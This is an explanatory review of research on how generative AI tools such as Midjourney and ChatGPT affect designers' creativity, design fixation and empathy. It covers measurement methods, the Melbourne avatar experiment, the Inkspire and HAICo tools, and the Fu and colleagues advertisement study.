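# Generative AI in design work: its effects on human creativity and empathy

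## What creativity and empathy mean in design, and how studies measure them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content from a written request. Examples include ChatGPT, a conversational assistant, and Midjourney, an image generator. Designers use it to look for ideas, draw them up, analyse interviews and sometimes play the part of a user. Researchers want to know whether using it makes designers more or less creative, and whether it improves or worsens their understanding of the people they design for.

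Generative AI could change the finished work, the range of work that many people produce together, the designer's own abilities and confidence, and the designer's understanding of users. One of these can change without the others. For example, a student might make a better poster with Midjourney today but be no better at making posters next week.

### From user research to a finished design

Suppose a railway company wants a new ticket machine for small stations without staff. The designers start with user research. They watch people buy tickets, interview some of them and read the complaints. They use this research to define the problem, perhaps that older passengers give up because the screen resets too quickly. Next they search for many possible ideas, a stage called ideation. These might include a machine with no time limit, a button that rings a human clerk, or a ticket the passenger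 buys by phone the day before. At this stage designers risk design fixation, which means clinging to an example or a first idea and exploring fewer alternatives. Finally, in implementation, the team picks one idea and refines it into a finished design that a factory can build.

The Design Council, a British body, represents the design process as the Double Diamond, a diagram that widens and narrows twice. The first and third phases, Discover and Develop, call for divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas from one starting point. The second and fourth, Define and Deliver, call for convergent thinking, which means narrowing the possibilities down to one good answer. Real projects don't follow this order so neatly. *Beyond Automation* (Khan, Shokrizadeh and Cheng, 2025) cites research in which designers switched between the two ways of thinking so often during ideation that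 they seemed to be doing both almost at once.

*AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026) surveyed 443 designers between August 2025 and February 2026 about their use of AI in each phase of their most recent project. About 80% had used AI in at least one phase, but only about a third of those users had used it in all four.

| Phase | Main work | Designers using AI | Leading type of tool, with its share of all tools named |
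|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | User research, open exploration | 71.8% | Conversational assistants, 57.8% |
| Define | Stating the problem | 65.5% | Conversational assistants, 61.7% |
| Develop | Generating and prototyping solutions | 52.1% | Image generators, 51.5% |
| Deliver | Testing, refining, finishing | 41.1% | Conversational assistants, 51.7% |

The questionnaire gave a list of tools to tick for each phase, but the list for Develop left out ChatGPT, so anyone who had used it there had to type the name in. This may explain part of the swing towards image generators in the column on tools. It does not affect the share of designers using AI, which comes from a separate yes-or-no question. The sample also has problems, because the two researchers recruited through their own networks and asked people to pass the survey on, 47% of respondents were in Iran, and 60% were in their twenties.

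In a second analysis of the same survey, *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026) compared three professions. Some 88% of product designers and 88% of UX/UI designers, who design the screens and workings of apps and websites, used AI, compared with 74% of industrial designers. The gap was associated more with the kind of project than with the job title, since designers working on physical objects had about a quarter of the odds of using AI that designers of digital products had. Designers in Iran also used AI less than designers elsewhere, so the overall figures may understate its use in other countries.

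Surveys of the technology industry report higher numbers. In Designer Fund's *AI in Design 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 900 designers, 91% used AI for design tasks every week, up from 54% a year before, and 75% used it daily. Designer Fund and Foundation Capital, which produced the survey together, are both investors and so not neutral, and the respondents lean towards software companies. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports that 58% of 1,033 creative workers used AI daily, based on a survey by Envato, which sells to that market. The exact level is uncertain, but the use is now routine. Among the 1,478 designers and builders in UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026), an AI tool was the second most-used design tool, after Figma, the common program for drawing screens.

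Designers use AI most in the early stages of a project, when they learn about people and look for ideas. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) found the same pattern among students at the Politecnico di Milano, who used generative AI mainly for research, writing and brainstorming, and less for the rest of a project. These early stages are also the ones that depend most on empathy and divergent thinking.

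### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually define creativity as a combination of novelty and usefulness. In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco (2026) use two examples to show why both are necessary. An airplane made of cinderblocks is highly original but cannot fly, while a reinvented wheel works perfectly but adds nothing new.

There are several ways to combine a design's originality (O) and usefulness (U), each rated from 0 to 1, into one creativity score. Suppose one ticket machine is very original but nearly useless (O = 0.9, U = 0.1) and another is middling on both (O = 0.5, U = 0.5). The sum, O + U, wrongly gives both machines 1.0. The product, O × U, lowers the first machine's score to 0.09, but it gives the second only 0.25, even though that machine was rated 0.5 on both. Kim and Runco propose the geometric mean, the square root of O × U, which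 gives 0.3 and 0.5 and is still zero if either rating is zero. They also allow unequal weights, so a railway company could make usefulness count for 70% of the score.

Many studies ask judges for a single creativity rating, which doesn't show whether novelty or usefulness changed. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. They used a study's overall creativity score where it had one and otherwise preferred a rating of originality or novelty. Their average therefore includes some ratings of novelty alone.

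Creativity can also be a quality of a person or of a product, and AI makes the distinction important. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from an old scheme that divides creativity into person, process, product and environment, then measure the person and the product separately. Judges rate the advertisements that people made, and the people take tests of creative thinking. Before generative AI, a striking advertisement could often count as fair evidence of a creative designer. When the designer uses an image generator, the software may have made the advertisement striking.

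Ratings of single designs cannot measure how varied a group's designs are. If ten designers each consult the same chatbot about the ticket machine and each propose a friendly talking screen, judges who see one proposal may find it fresh, but the railway company that sees all ten has received only one idea. This narrowing is called homogenisation. Holzner and colleagues found that people working with AI produced ideas that scored higher for creativity (g = 0.27) but were much less diverse (g = −0.86) than those of people working without it. Here g is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores spread. The studies mostly used models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the exact effect sizes are dated.

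### Judges, paperclips and anagrams

The most respected way to measure the creativity of finished work is a panel of experts. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed, people who know the field rate a set of works for creativity. Each judge works alone, without a scoring guide, and compares the works with one another. The technique is based on Amabile's idea that a product is creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative" (quoted in Jeffries, 2015, *A CAT with caveats*). In studies of AI, the judges should also not know which works were made with AI, since someone who dislikes AI may rate those works lower.

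Creativity scores depend a good deal on who the judges are. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had 10 published poets and 106 college students rate 205 very short science-fiction poems. The students gave higher scores, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. The two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.2, so the students' ratings accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the poets'. The students also agreed less among themselves. On a consistency scale where researchers generally want at least 0.7, ten poets would reach 0.80 and ten students 0.58. Ordinary people's opinions matter more for a product they will use, such as a ticket machine, than these results for poems might suggest. But ratings from online volunteers and from professional designers still reflect different opinions.

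Even experts can disagree when they judge design. When Jeffries tried the method on graphic work, his first judges had a consistency of only 0.56 for T-shirt graphics and 0.69 for lettering that turned words into pictures. He suspected that some of them were rewarding technical polish. In the main study, he had 16 professional graphic designers rate 60 student works and told some of them to disregard technical execution. Agreement was acceptable throughout, and higher among the judges given that instruction. Image generators produce polished work for anyone who types a request, so a study that compares AI-assisted work with unaided sketches may measure polish as much as ideas if its judges aren't told to disregard execution.

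Researchers can also measure creativity by counting rather than judging, which suits the ideation stage. Fluency is the number of ideas, flexibility is the number of different kinds of idea, and originality here means how rarely other people come up with the same idea. The standard exercise is the Alternative Uses Test, in which people list unusual uses for an ordinary object. In the 1960 original, *Alternate Uses*, people give up to six uses for each of six objects, including a brick, according to the publisher, Mind Garden. A use counts if the object could really serve that purpose, and if it is different from the normal use and not too vague.

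Fu and colleagues gave participants two minutes to list uses for each of two objects, with a paperclip as the worked example. Suppose someone writes that a paperclip could eject the SIM card from a phone, press the reset button on a router, hang an ornament and become a tiny sculpture. Their fluency, the number of uses, is 4. Their flexibility, the number of different kinds of use, is 3 because the SIM card and the router both involve poking a small hole, though another scorer might group the uses differently. Originality depends on what the other participants wrote.

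Because scoring answers by hand is slow, Beaty, Johnson and colleagues (2022) study an automatic substitute in *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task*. Software estimates how far an answer is in meaning from the object, so "sculpture" is further from "paperclip" than "bookmark" is. These distances correlate with human ratings of creativity, and to make the scores more reliable, they selected thirteen objects, including a brick, a pencil and a sock. Distance measures only the novelty half of creativity, so an answer that makes no sense can score well.

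For convergent thinking, researchers often use an anagram test, in which people rearrange the letters of one word to make another, such as "lamp" into "palm". Fu and colleagues counted how many each person solved in three minutes. Every puzzle has a right answer, which makes scoring easy but also means the test is only loosely related to design, where choosing well among six ticket machines involves weighing passengers, cost and taste. The test also favours people with a large English vocabulary. Both this test and the alternative uses test quickly measure how a person performs without AI. They were made for humans, and *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026) warns that nobody has yet validated such tests for AI models, so a chatbot's high score on alternative uses does not establish that it is creative.

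### Two kinds of empathy

Designers often mean different things by empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks, feels and needs. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to that person's feelings. Someone designing a ticket machine could correctly work out that a passenger is afraid of holding up the queue without feeling anything for her, or could sympathize with her but misunderstand what troubles her. Understanding her fear is more useful for designing the machine, although sympathy may keep the designer asking questions.

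Empathy can also be a lasting trait or a response to one situation. Grech, Georgiev and colleagues (2026), in *I am not entirely an empath*, studied how the two relate. In virtual reality, participants tried to order from a restaurant menu as someone with a vision impairment, then wrote down what they had thought and felt. The researchers scored these reflections for cognitive and affective empathy. People who generally feel more concern for others also showed more affective empathy in the restaurant. Cognitive empathy seemed to depend more on the details of the setting. A tool might therefore change a designer's understanding of one group of users without changing the designer's character.

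Researchers usually measure empathy as a trait with a questionnaire. The most common is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which has 28 statements that people rate on a five-point scale. Two of its four parts, perspective-taking and the tendency to imagine oneself in the lives of fictional characters, are used to measure cognitive empathy. The other two, concern for others and distress at their suffering, are used to measure affective empathy. Because people rate themselves, their wish to look kind can raise their scores, and a designer who misreads users may still sincerely agree that they see things from other people's side.

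Empathic accuracy measures how closely a guess about someone's thoughts or feelings matches that person's own report. In a typical procedure, a passenger talks on video about buying a ticket, then watches the recording and notes what she was thinking or feeling at certain moments. A designer watches the same recording and writes down a guess for each of those moments. Independent raters compare each guess with her note and score it 0 for a miss, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a close match.

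In an invented case with ten moments, the maximum score is 20 points. A designer who gets four guesses right (8 points), three partly right (3 points) and three wrong (0 points) scores 11 out of 20, an empathic accuracy of 55%. A guess of "she was in a hurry" might count as partly right if the passenger had written "I was scared the man behind me would get angry".

The score covers only cognitive empathy, and it depends on the passenger knowing and admitting what she felt. Grech and colleagues note that designers can read users more accurately when they share a culture or gender with them, so a higher score doesn't always reflect greater skill. Still, the passenger can show that the designer guessed wrong. A synthetic user, an AI system that answers a designer's questions as if it were a user, has no such report of its own experience to check a guess against.

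### Comparing with AI and without it

Researchers commonly set up the experiment in one of two ways. In a between-subjects experiment, they randomly assign participants to design either with AI or without it. Nobody does both, so nothing can carry over from one condition to the other. But people differ greatly, and the result is misleading if the talented designers happen to land in one group. Only a large number of participants makes that unlikely.

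In a within-subjects experiment, each participant works both with and without AI, and researchers compare each person's results in the two conditions. This removes differences in talent, so a few dozen people can be enough. Fu and colleagues had 36 participants, who each spent 25 minutes designing advertisements with ChatGPT and 25 minutes without AI. The order of the sessions can affect the results, because people warm up, get tired, or carry an idea from the first session into the second. Researchers usually counterbalance the order, with half the participants starting with AI and half without, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. Holzner and colleagues considered counterbalancing insufficient for their purposes and included only between-subjects experiments in their pool.

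Suppose a designer lists 12 ideas for the ticket machine working alone and 20 with a chatbot. The designer and the program produced those 20 together, so the count doesn't show whether the designer learned from the program, learned nothing or grew lazy. Only a new task without the chatbot can distinguish these effects. If the designer now lists 15 ideas alone, that suggests they learned something. If they list 9, they may have lost some ability, but a comparison group that never had the chatbot is needed to rule out boredom.

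Fu and colleagues tested each participant on alternative uses and anagrams, without AI, immediately after each session. A test at that point can detect a brief improvement or fatigue, but not the effects of a year of daily use. If AI did change people for more than a few minutes, the within-subjects design would weaken the comparison, because participants who began with ChatGPT would carry the change into their session without it.

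## Sketching with an image generator: the experiment on design fixation

David Jansson and Steven Smith named design fixation in 1991 and defined it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what designers come up with. If the ticket machine's designers start by studying a photograph of the old machine, they may put the banknote slot in the same place without asking whether it belongs there.

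Jansson and Smith gave people a design problem, such as a bicycle rack for a car, and showed half of them a picture of an existing solution. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that those who saw the picture repeated its features unusually often on all four problems tested. Both groups produced about the same number of designs. Later researchers found that designers copy even the flawed parts of an example. But some attempts to reproduce the effect failed, and some of the apparent copying came from designers' familiarity with similar products.

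An image generator quickly gives a designer many examples. These could show possibilities beyond the designer's first idea, or they could be more pictures to copy.

### The avatar experiment

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Melbourne, reports the best-known test. Sixty students of subjects from art to engineering each had 20 minutes to sketch as many different avatars for a chatbot as possible, working alone with pens and paper. All had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in it professionally. The brief described the chatbot as "kind, loving, caring, and intelligent" and included an example, a cute robot, with a note that it was for reference only. The researchers had drawn the robot with 14 features, such as its arms and legs, that they could look for in the students'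 sketches.

The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three conditions. One group had no aid, one could search Google Images, and one could use Midjourney V4, which returned four pictures for each typed request. The results reflect that version, which was the default when the experiment took place in May 2023, and participants whose use of it the researchers call somewhat naive. All three groups saw the robot, so the experiment measures how a supply of pictures affects people who already have an example in front of them.

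Nobody rated how good the avatars were. Instead, two evaluators who did not know the aims of the experiment counted how many of the robot's features each sketch repeated. They also sorted all 277 sketches into kinds, such as sketches with a similar body or shape, and ended up with 83. From these counts the researchers calculated three scores, each running from 0 to 1:

- Fixation = features of the example that the sketch repeats ÷ 14
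- Variety = (kinds of avatar the person drew − 1) ÷ (83 − 1)
- Originality = 1 − (other participants who drew that kind of avatar ÷ 59)

Suppose a participant draws three similar robots, a cat and a tree. Those are three kinds of avatar, so the variety score is 2 ÷ 82, or about 0.02. If one robot has seven of the example's features, its fixation score is 0.5. If six other people also drew cats, the cat's originality is 1 − 6/59, or about 0.9. Variety scores are always very low because participants can't draw 83 kinds of avatar in 20 minutes, so the scores are useful only for comparing groups.

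### From 24% to 35% of the robot

A typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the robot's 14 features when the person had no aid, 4.6 with Google Images and 4.9 with Midjourney. These figures come from a probit model, which the researchers used instead of simply averaging the fixation scores. The model estimated a number for each condition and converted it into the probability that a sketch would repeat a given feature. That probability is the share of the bell curve that lies below the number, so 0 means 50% and negative numbers mean less. The number was −0.71 with no aid, which gives 24%. Google Images added 0.27, which makes −0.44, or 33%, and Midjourney added 0.32, which makes −0.39, or 35%.

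The researchers put the probability that Midjourney increased copying at practically 100%, but they were less certain about the size of the increase. Their range for the effect runs from 0.11 to 0.55, which corresponds to repeating 27% to 44% of the features.

The evidence on the other measures is weaker. The table converts the published estimates into ordinary quantities. For the number of sketches, it assumes that the model excluded each person's first sketch, because the estimates match the total of 277 only in that case.

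| Measure | No aid | Google Images | Midjourney | Probability that Midjourney made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example's features repeated in a sketch | 24% | 33% | 35% | nearly 100% |
| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 76% |
| Kinds of avatar per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 86% |
| Other participants who drew the same kind | 14% | 15% | 17% | 97% |

People with Midjourney drew about one sketch fewer than people without it, though the probability of 76% is too low to rule out chance. They drew fewer mainly because they had less time to draw. The estimates imply that typing requests and looking at pictures took up roughly a quarter of their drawing time, and while drawing they were no slower than the unaided group. Midjourney was slow to return pictures in 2023, so a faster generator might take up less time. But people with Google Images got their pictures instantly and drew even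 fewer sketches.

People who draw fewer sketches usually draw fewer kinds. When the researchers adjusted for the number of sketches, the effect of Google Images on variety disappeared and that of Midjourney halved, with only slight evidence that any remained. The fall in originality is more certain but very small. A typical avatar drawn with no aid was of a kind that about 8 of the 59 other participants had also drawn, compared with about 10 for one drawn with Midjourney. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues report "fewer ideas, with less variety and lower originality" in their abstract, but they call the effects on originality negligible in their results, and only the increase in copying is well supported.

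### From the brief to the prompt to the sketch

To find out why people copied more, the researchers read the prompts that the 20 people in that group had typed into Midjourney. The 117 prompts averaged 3.5 words, and two-thirds contained a word from the brief or a term to do with robots. One participant's first prompt was "kind loving caring robot". The pictures matched the prompts, and 44% of the 468 were humanoid robots much like the example.

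The more of the example robot's features appeared in the latest set of pictures, the more tended to appear in the participant's next sketch, with a correlation of 0.56 over 82 sketches. One participant explained, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it". So a person could put the example's features into the prompt, get them back in four pictures, and copy them into the next sketch. All four pictures were better drawn than anything the participant could manage in a minute.

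This explanation is plausible, but the correlation does not prove it. Somebody who has already settled on a robot will both ask for robots and draw them, so the sketches would resemble the pictures even if the pictures had no influence. The prompts are also ambiguous evidence, because typing "chatbot" is a natural way to begin when the task is to design a chatbot's avatar, and it need not show that the person was stuck. And a participant who openly describes copying and tweaking is hardly adhering blindly, and may have chosen a sensible way to fill a page in 20 minutes.

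The fixation score can also be too low. One participant typed "goddess", drew a woman's face, and then drew two more that closely resembled the pictures on the screen. A woman's face has few of the robot's features, so these sketches got low fixation scores. The researchers call this fixation displacement, meaning that the person becomes fixated on the AI's pictures instead of the original example. They also describe a participant who used the tool much better, starting with prompts such as "dragon" and moving on to the idea of intelligence. This participant then tried a robot based on Einstein and, after eight sets of pictures, drew an abstract figure that looked nothing like the example.

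### Is it the AI, or is it looking at pictures?

Google Images increased copying nearly as much as Midjourney did. The difference was about two percentage points, or a quarter of one feature, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about either tool. The experiment is good evidence that people copied more when they had a source of pictures beside them, but it gives little evidence that AI-generated pictures led to more copying than pictures found online.

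Broader research on examples supports that reading, and also makes the result look less bad for designers. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, pooled 43 design studies, all from before generative AI. People copied from the examples they saw and explored fewer kinds of idea, but their ideas were more novel. Ideas with more copying also tended to be of higher quality. The gains were greatest when people saw few examples and uncommon ones, perhaps because an unusual example leads designers to explore in depth ideas they would not otherwise have considered. A cute robot is about the most common picture of a chatbot, so people who ask for more robots get additional common examples.

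In *The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type*, Ge and Hou (2025) gave 84 students of environmental design two reference pictures based on China's Terracotta Warriors and asked how a single warrior and horse could give visitors the feeling of a vast army. Half described what they wanted to ChatGPT in words, and half used Midjourney to turn the reference pictures into new ones. Eight experts rated the ideas from 1 to 7. The students with ChatGPT scored higher for originality (3.69 against 2.81) and for number of ideas, but their ideas also repeated more from the AI's pictures (3.84 against 3.00). Every student used AI, so the experiment cannot show whether either group did better than it would have done without it.

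*GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education* (Xia, Qi and Jin, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the avatar one. It also had three groups, made up of 45 industrial design students who used no tool, Pinterest (a site for collecting and searching images) or Midjourney. Each student had 160 minutes to design a wooden toy that would exercise the minds of older people. Ten experts then rated the drawings without knowing which tool the student had used. Students with no tool scored lowest for originality and Midjourney users highest. For usability and feasibility, Midjourney users scored lowest and Pinterest users highest. The paper shows the scores only in a chart and gives no statistical test results, so the differences could be small.

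The two experiments seem to have conflicting results on originality, but they measured it differently. In Melbourne, an avatar was original if few other participants had drawn that kind, so a person who drew five robots scored poorly. Xia and colleagues' experts rated one developed drawing per student, regardless of how many ideas the student had considered. Their students were also not shown an example first, and they had eight times as long, so they could spend an hour on Midjourney without running out of time. Much as in Melbourne, though, the Midjourney group tried few prompts and relied heavily on single pictures. A student who stops at the first striking picture can end up with a toy that experts find original but older people cannot use.

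*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* describes a laboratory experiment on design work in which generative AI even reduced fixation during ideation. The effect of generative AI on fixation seems to depend a good deal on the task and the measure, so the 2023 result should not be taken as representative.

### Inkspire: a generator that starts from a pen stroke

If people get stuck because they type the obvious words and then copy a finished picture, a different kind of tool might help. For *Inkspire* (2025), Lin, Kittur and colleagues spent a day with seven professional designers at a large car company to find out what bothered them about image generators. The designers found typing an unnatural way to design, and they got dull results when they asked for abstract qualities, such as a "protective" car. The pictures also looked "too complete" to build on, so designers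 could only accept or discard them.

The researchers built Inkspire to address each complaint. Someone designing a protective car first asks for analogies, and a language model lists concrete things from nature, architecture and fashion that suggest protection, such as a tortoise or a bunker. The designer picks the tortoise and starts to draw. After every pen stroke, the software generates a new picture of a car based on the drawing so far and the chosen analogy. It then reduces the picture to its main outlines and shows them faintly under the drawing. The designer can trace a line they like or draw across it to take the design in another direction.

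Generating a picture from a single line takes a lot of guesswork, so the software follows the drawing loosely at first and more closely as the user adds strokes. The strength of the drawing's control over the picture after *n* strokes is 7 − 4 × 0.5^(*n*/3). It starts at 3, reaches 5 after three strokes and 6.6 after ten, and never goes above 7.

Lin and colleagues compared Inkspire with ControlNet, software that makes an image generator follow a drawing. Their ControlNet version had a box for typing prompts and a canvas for sketching, but no analogies or outlines, and it made a picture only when the user asked. Six professional designers and six novices used both tools, designing a lamp on the theme of serenity with one and a chair on the theme of fluidity with the other. The researchers varied the order. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Inkspire higher for exploration (5.83 against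 3.83) and inspiration (5.92 against 4.00). They also rated their final designs higher with Inkspire (5.92 against 4.58), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Participants' recorded behavior also supports this. They made about 60 strokes each with ControlNet, often finishing a drawing before they asked for a picture, and about 17 with Inkspire. One participant using ControlNet typed "serenity lamp" and then kept adding details to that phrase, such as clear glass and a black base. The same person tried silk, a river and a waterfall when designing the chair with Inkspire. On a measure of how similar each person's prompts were in meaning, participants scored 0.76 with ControlNet and 0.51 with Inkspire.

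Lin and colleagues conclude that Inkspire helped people avoid fixation, but they did not measure fixation as the Melbourne researchers had. Participants saw no example whose features could turn up in their designs, and no outside judge rated the lamps and chairs. The prompts became more varied partly because the software suggested words. The experiment had 12 participants and compared several new features, tested together, with an ordinary sketch-based generator. Both tools accepted drawings, so it did not compare sketching with prompting.

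Two other experiments test parts of that bundle separately. Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026), in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, tested the sketching. Nine design students spent 20 minutes on each of three mascots, using a different version of an image generator for each: one controlled by typing, one by drawing alone, and one by drawing plus a few descriptive words. The two drawing versions were designed to return rough, pencil-like pictures. The students then put their own ideas on paper, and two experts assessed the ideas without knowing which version the students had used. The students produced 68 ideas after drawing alone, 55 after typing and 54 after drawing with words. The lead for drawing alone is uncertain, with a 74% probability that it was more than chance. Results for typing and drawing alone were inconclusive on variety, originality and quality, and adding words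 to the drawing probably made ideas slightly less original.

The students preferred typing. They found drawing alone less enjoyable and felt that it helped them explore less, although it had yielded the most ideas. Given this mismatch, high ratings for exploration are weak evidence that a tool helps people explore more widely. Inkspire does have the advantage of combining drawing with analogies and an immediate response, and its users liked it.

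Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, tested the other part, offering ideas before pictures. When a user asks for a poster, their tool, HAICo, first shows a grid of short idea cards drawn from sources as different as mythology and internet jokes. It makes a full-size poster only after the user has chosen or written an idea. Twenty-four people without formal design training each made one set of posters with HAICo and another with ChatGPT, on themes such as spending less time on the phone. Both tools ran on the same OpenAI models, so any difference had to come from how people worked with them.

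Judges who did not know which tool had been used for each poster rated those made with HAICo as more novel, at 3.22 out of 5 against 2.41. The posters that each person made with HAICo also differed more from one another, scoring 0.48 against 0.36 on a software measure of how unlike two images are. Usefulness did not differ significantly. Four of the five judges had taken part in the experiment, but their own posters made up less than 5% of those each of them rated.

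Part of the extra novelty came from the software, because the cards already contained unusual ideas. Still, the result suggests that the order of work matters. With the same models, people who saw a range of ideas before any finished picture made more varied posters. In the avatar experiment, people got the finished pictures first. Wen and colleagues had no group working with pen and paper, so they could not tell whether HAICo's users explored more widely than they would have without AI, or only more widely than they did with ChatGPT.

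## Advertisements made with ChatGPT: more novel, no more useful

People made more novel posters with HAICo than with ChatGPT, but not significantly more useful ones. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that people made more novel advertisements with ChatGPT than with ordinary design software, but not significantly more useful ones. Their experiment also had real clients, who wanted the designs to work.

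### An advertisement for a research group

The client, the Digital Youth Lab at the University of Washington, had just launched a website inviting students and parents to take part in its research. The 36 participants designed square social media advertisements for the site, each of which had to include the lab's name, a set sentence and a logo. Most participants were design students or recent graduates, and about a quarter rated themselves advanced or expert designers. The makers of the three best designs won an extra $40.

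In one session, participants used ChatGPT, which made pictures with the image generator DALL-E 3, and could open other programs to fix garbled words or cut out part of a picture. In the other, they used their normal software, mostly Photoshop, Figma or Canva, and could search the web for stock pictures and icons. The experiment therefore compares AI with a normal way of working, whereas the group without an aid in the avatar experiment had only pens and paper.

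Participants could submit one or two designs per session, and they made about as many with ChatGPT as without it. After the researchers removed five designs that broke the rules, 53 made with ChatGPT and 52 made without it remained.

Five members of the lab acted as clients and rated all 105 designs. 155 volunteers from the online research website LabintheWild rated ten designs each, so each design received about 15 volunteer ratings. The researchers did not tell either group which designs involved AI. Both groups rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that a design was creative, weird and visually appealing, and the clients also rated whether it represented their organisation well. To measure usefulness, the researchers asked the clients to rate how well the advertisement would perform in a campaign, on an 11-point scale, and asked the volunteers whether they would click on it.

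### What a coefficient of 0.81 means

The table shows how ratings of the AI-supported designs differed from ratings of the unaided ones.

| Judgement | Clients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Weird | +1.30 | +0.66 |
| Visually appealing | +0.26 (could be chance) | +0.45 |
| Useful | +0.02 (could be chance) | 0.00 |
| Right for the organisation | −0.19 (could be chance) | not asked |

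These figures are coefficients from a statistical model that estimates how much AI support shifts the ratings. The model includes a separate baseline for each rater, participant and design, because some raters are harsher than others and some participants make better advertisements whatever tool they use.

Fu and colleagues do not state the units, so the result can be read in two ways. If the model treats ratings as ordinary numbers, +0.81 means an advertisement that would have averaged 4.0 for creativity without AI averages about 4.8 with it.

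If the model treats ratings as ordered categories, which is common for scales like these, +0.81 is a change in log-odds. It multiplies the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by e^0.81, or about 2.25. If half of the clients' creativity ratings for unaided designs were 5 or higher, the odds would be 1 to 1. With AI they would be 2.25 to 1, so about 69% of ratings would be 5 or higher. For weirdness, the odds would be about 3.7 times as high with AI, so if 20% of ratings for unaided designs were 5 or higher, about 48% would be with AI.

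On either reading, the effects on creativity and weirdness are large and the estimated effect on usefulness is practically zero. The clients' figure for usefulness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to +0.34, and the volunteers' from −0.22 to +0.22. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a gain in usefulness as big as the gain in creativity, but it could have missed a small gain or loss.

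Like the clients, the participants did not favor the advertisements made with ChatGPT. When asked to pick their best advertisement, 17 of the 36 chose one they had made with ChatGPT and 19 chose one they had made without it. They knew which ones they had made with ChatGPT, so pride in their own work may have influenced some of them.

### Bright colours and unreadable words

The clients' written comments suggest why the more creative designs were no more useful. Clients liked the bright colours and eye-catching layouts of the AI-supported designs, and one guessed that such pictures would be more noticeable in a brief advertisement. They also praised the variety of children and technologies in the pictures, whereas some unaided designs relied on stock pictures of white human hands and white robot hands.

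But the clients also found several AI-supported designs "too busy", with too many colours and icons, and could not read the text in some. Others included irrelevant elements, such as background graphs unconnected to the message. One client thought that the people beside the children in a picture looked like adults, which made a hand on a child "immediately disturbing". Someone scrolling past an advertisement has a second or two to find out who it is from and what it is for. A picture that catches their attention but puzzles them does not get the message across, and these two effects could cancel out in a rating of usefulness.

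This explanation fits the ratings, but it rests on optional remarks from five people, which a single researcher sorted into themes. Some of the complaints may be out of date, since newer image generators render text much more reliably than DALL-E 3. Clutter and odd social situations are harder to fix, because the software has to account for the advertisement's purpose. Fu and colleagues also suspect that companies tune their image generators to produce surprising pictures, but they did not test this. They recommend that designers check each AI-supported design separately for legibility, message and fit with the brand, so that they don't mistake novelty for quality.

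The clients' opinions of AI may have affected their ratings. Nobody had told them which designs involved AI, but they could sometimes tell. In the comments, one client described a picture as "super AI generated, and not in a good way".

### Is it still creativity?

Fu and colleagues conclude that generative AI separates novelty from usefulness, because the AI-supported designs were more novel than the unaided ones but about as useful.

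Under Kim and Runco's formula, a design that is more original but no more useful still counts as more creative. If its originality rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and its usefulness stays at 0.5, the geometric mean rises from 0.45 to 0.55. But a client who pays for clicks gains nothing from the added originality. Novelty matters more in ideation, when a designer can still turn a strange idea into a workable one, than in a finished advertisement.

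It's less clear that novelty increased, because none of the questions asked whether a design was new. The closest were "creative" and "weird", and a design can be weird because it contains a mistake, such as a face that looks not quite human. The increase in weirdness was much larger in the ratings from the clients, who had backgrounds in design and technology, than in those from the volunteers. Part of that difference may have come from faults that the volunteers missed or didn't mind.

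Both groups rated the AI-supported designs as more creative but no more useful, so they seem to have used "creative" to mean something like striking or unusual.

### Do ratings predict clicks?

Fu and colleagues did not run the advertisements, so the usefulness scores are predictions. Running the advertisements online could test these predictions, because platforms record the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

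In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 2,234 people make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, each working with either another person or an AI agent. Both kinds of team could generate pictures with DALL-E 3. Another 1,168 people rated the 11,024 advertisements, and the researchers then ran about 2,000 of them on the social network X, where they were viewed 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times.

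The ratings predicted clicks only slightly. One extra point out of seven for the quality of the text was associated with about 3.5% more clicks. Only 0.14% of views led to a click, so that is about five more clicks per 100,000 views. Ratings of the image did not predict the click-through rate. Neither did agreement with "I am likely to click on this ad", which is almost the same question that Fu and colleagues asked their volunteers. However, that result comes from a model that also included the text and image ratings. The three ratings overlap, so the question about clicking might predict something on its own. The advertisements also averaged fewer than four clicks each, so a weak link would be hard to detect.

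Ratings predicted the performance of groups of advertisements better than that of single ones. Raters were about equally willing to click on advertisements from both kinds of team, and the two sets did about equally well on X. That makes the average effect of zero in Fu and colleagues' experiment more believable, even if nobody could use the scores to pick the winning design. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, analysed only the advertisements made with the AI agent and found a similar pattern. Text rated one standard deviation higher went with 7.0% more clicks, and images rated one standard deviation higher went with a 3.9% lower cost per click.

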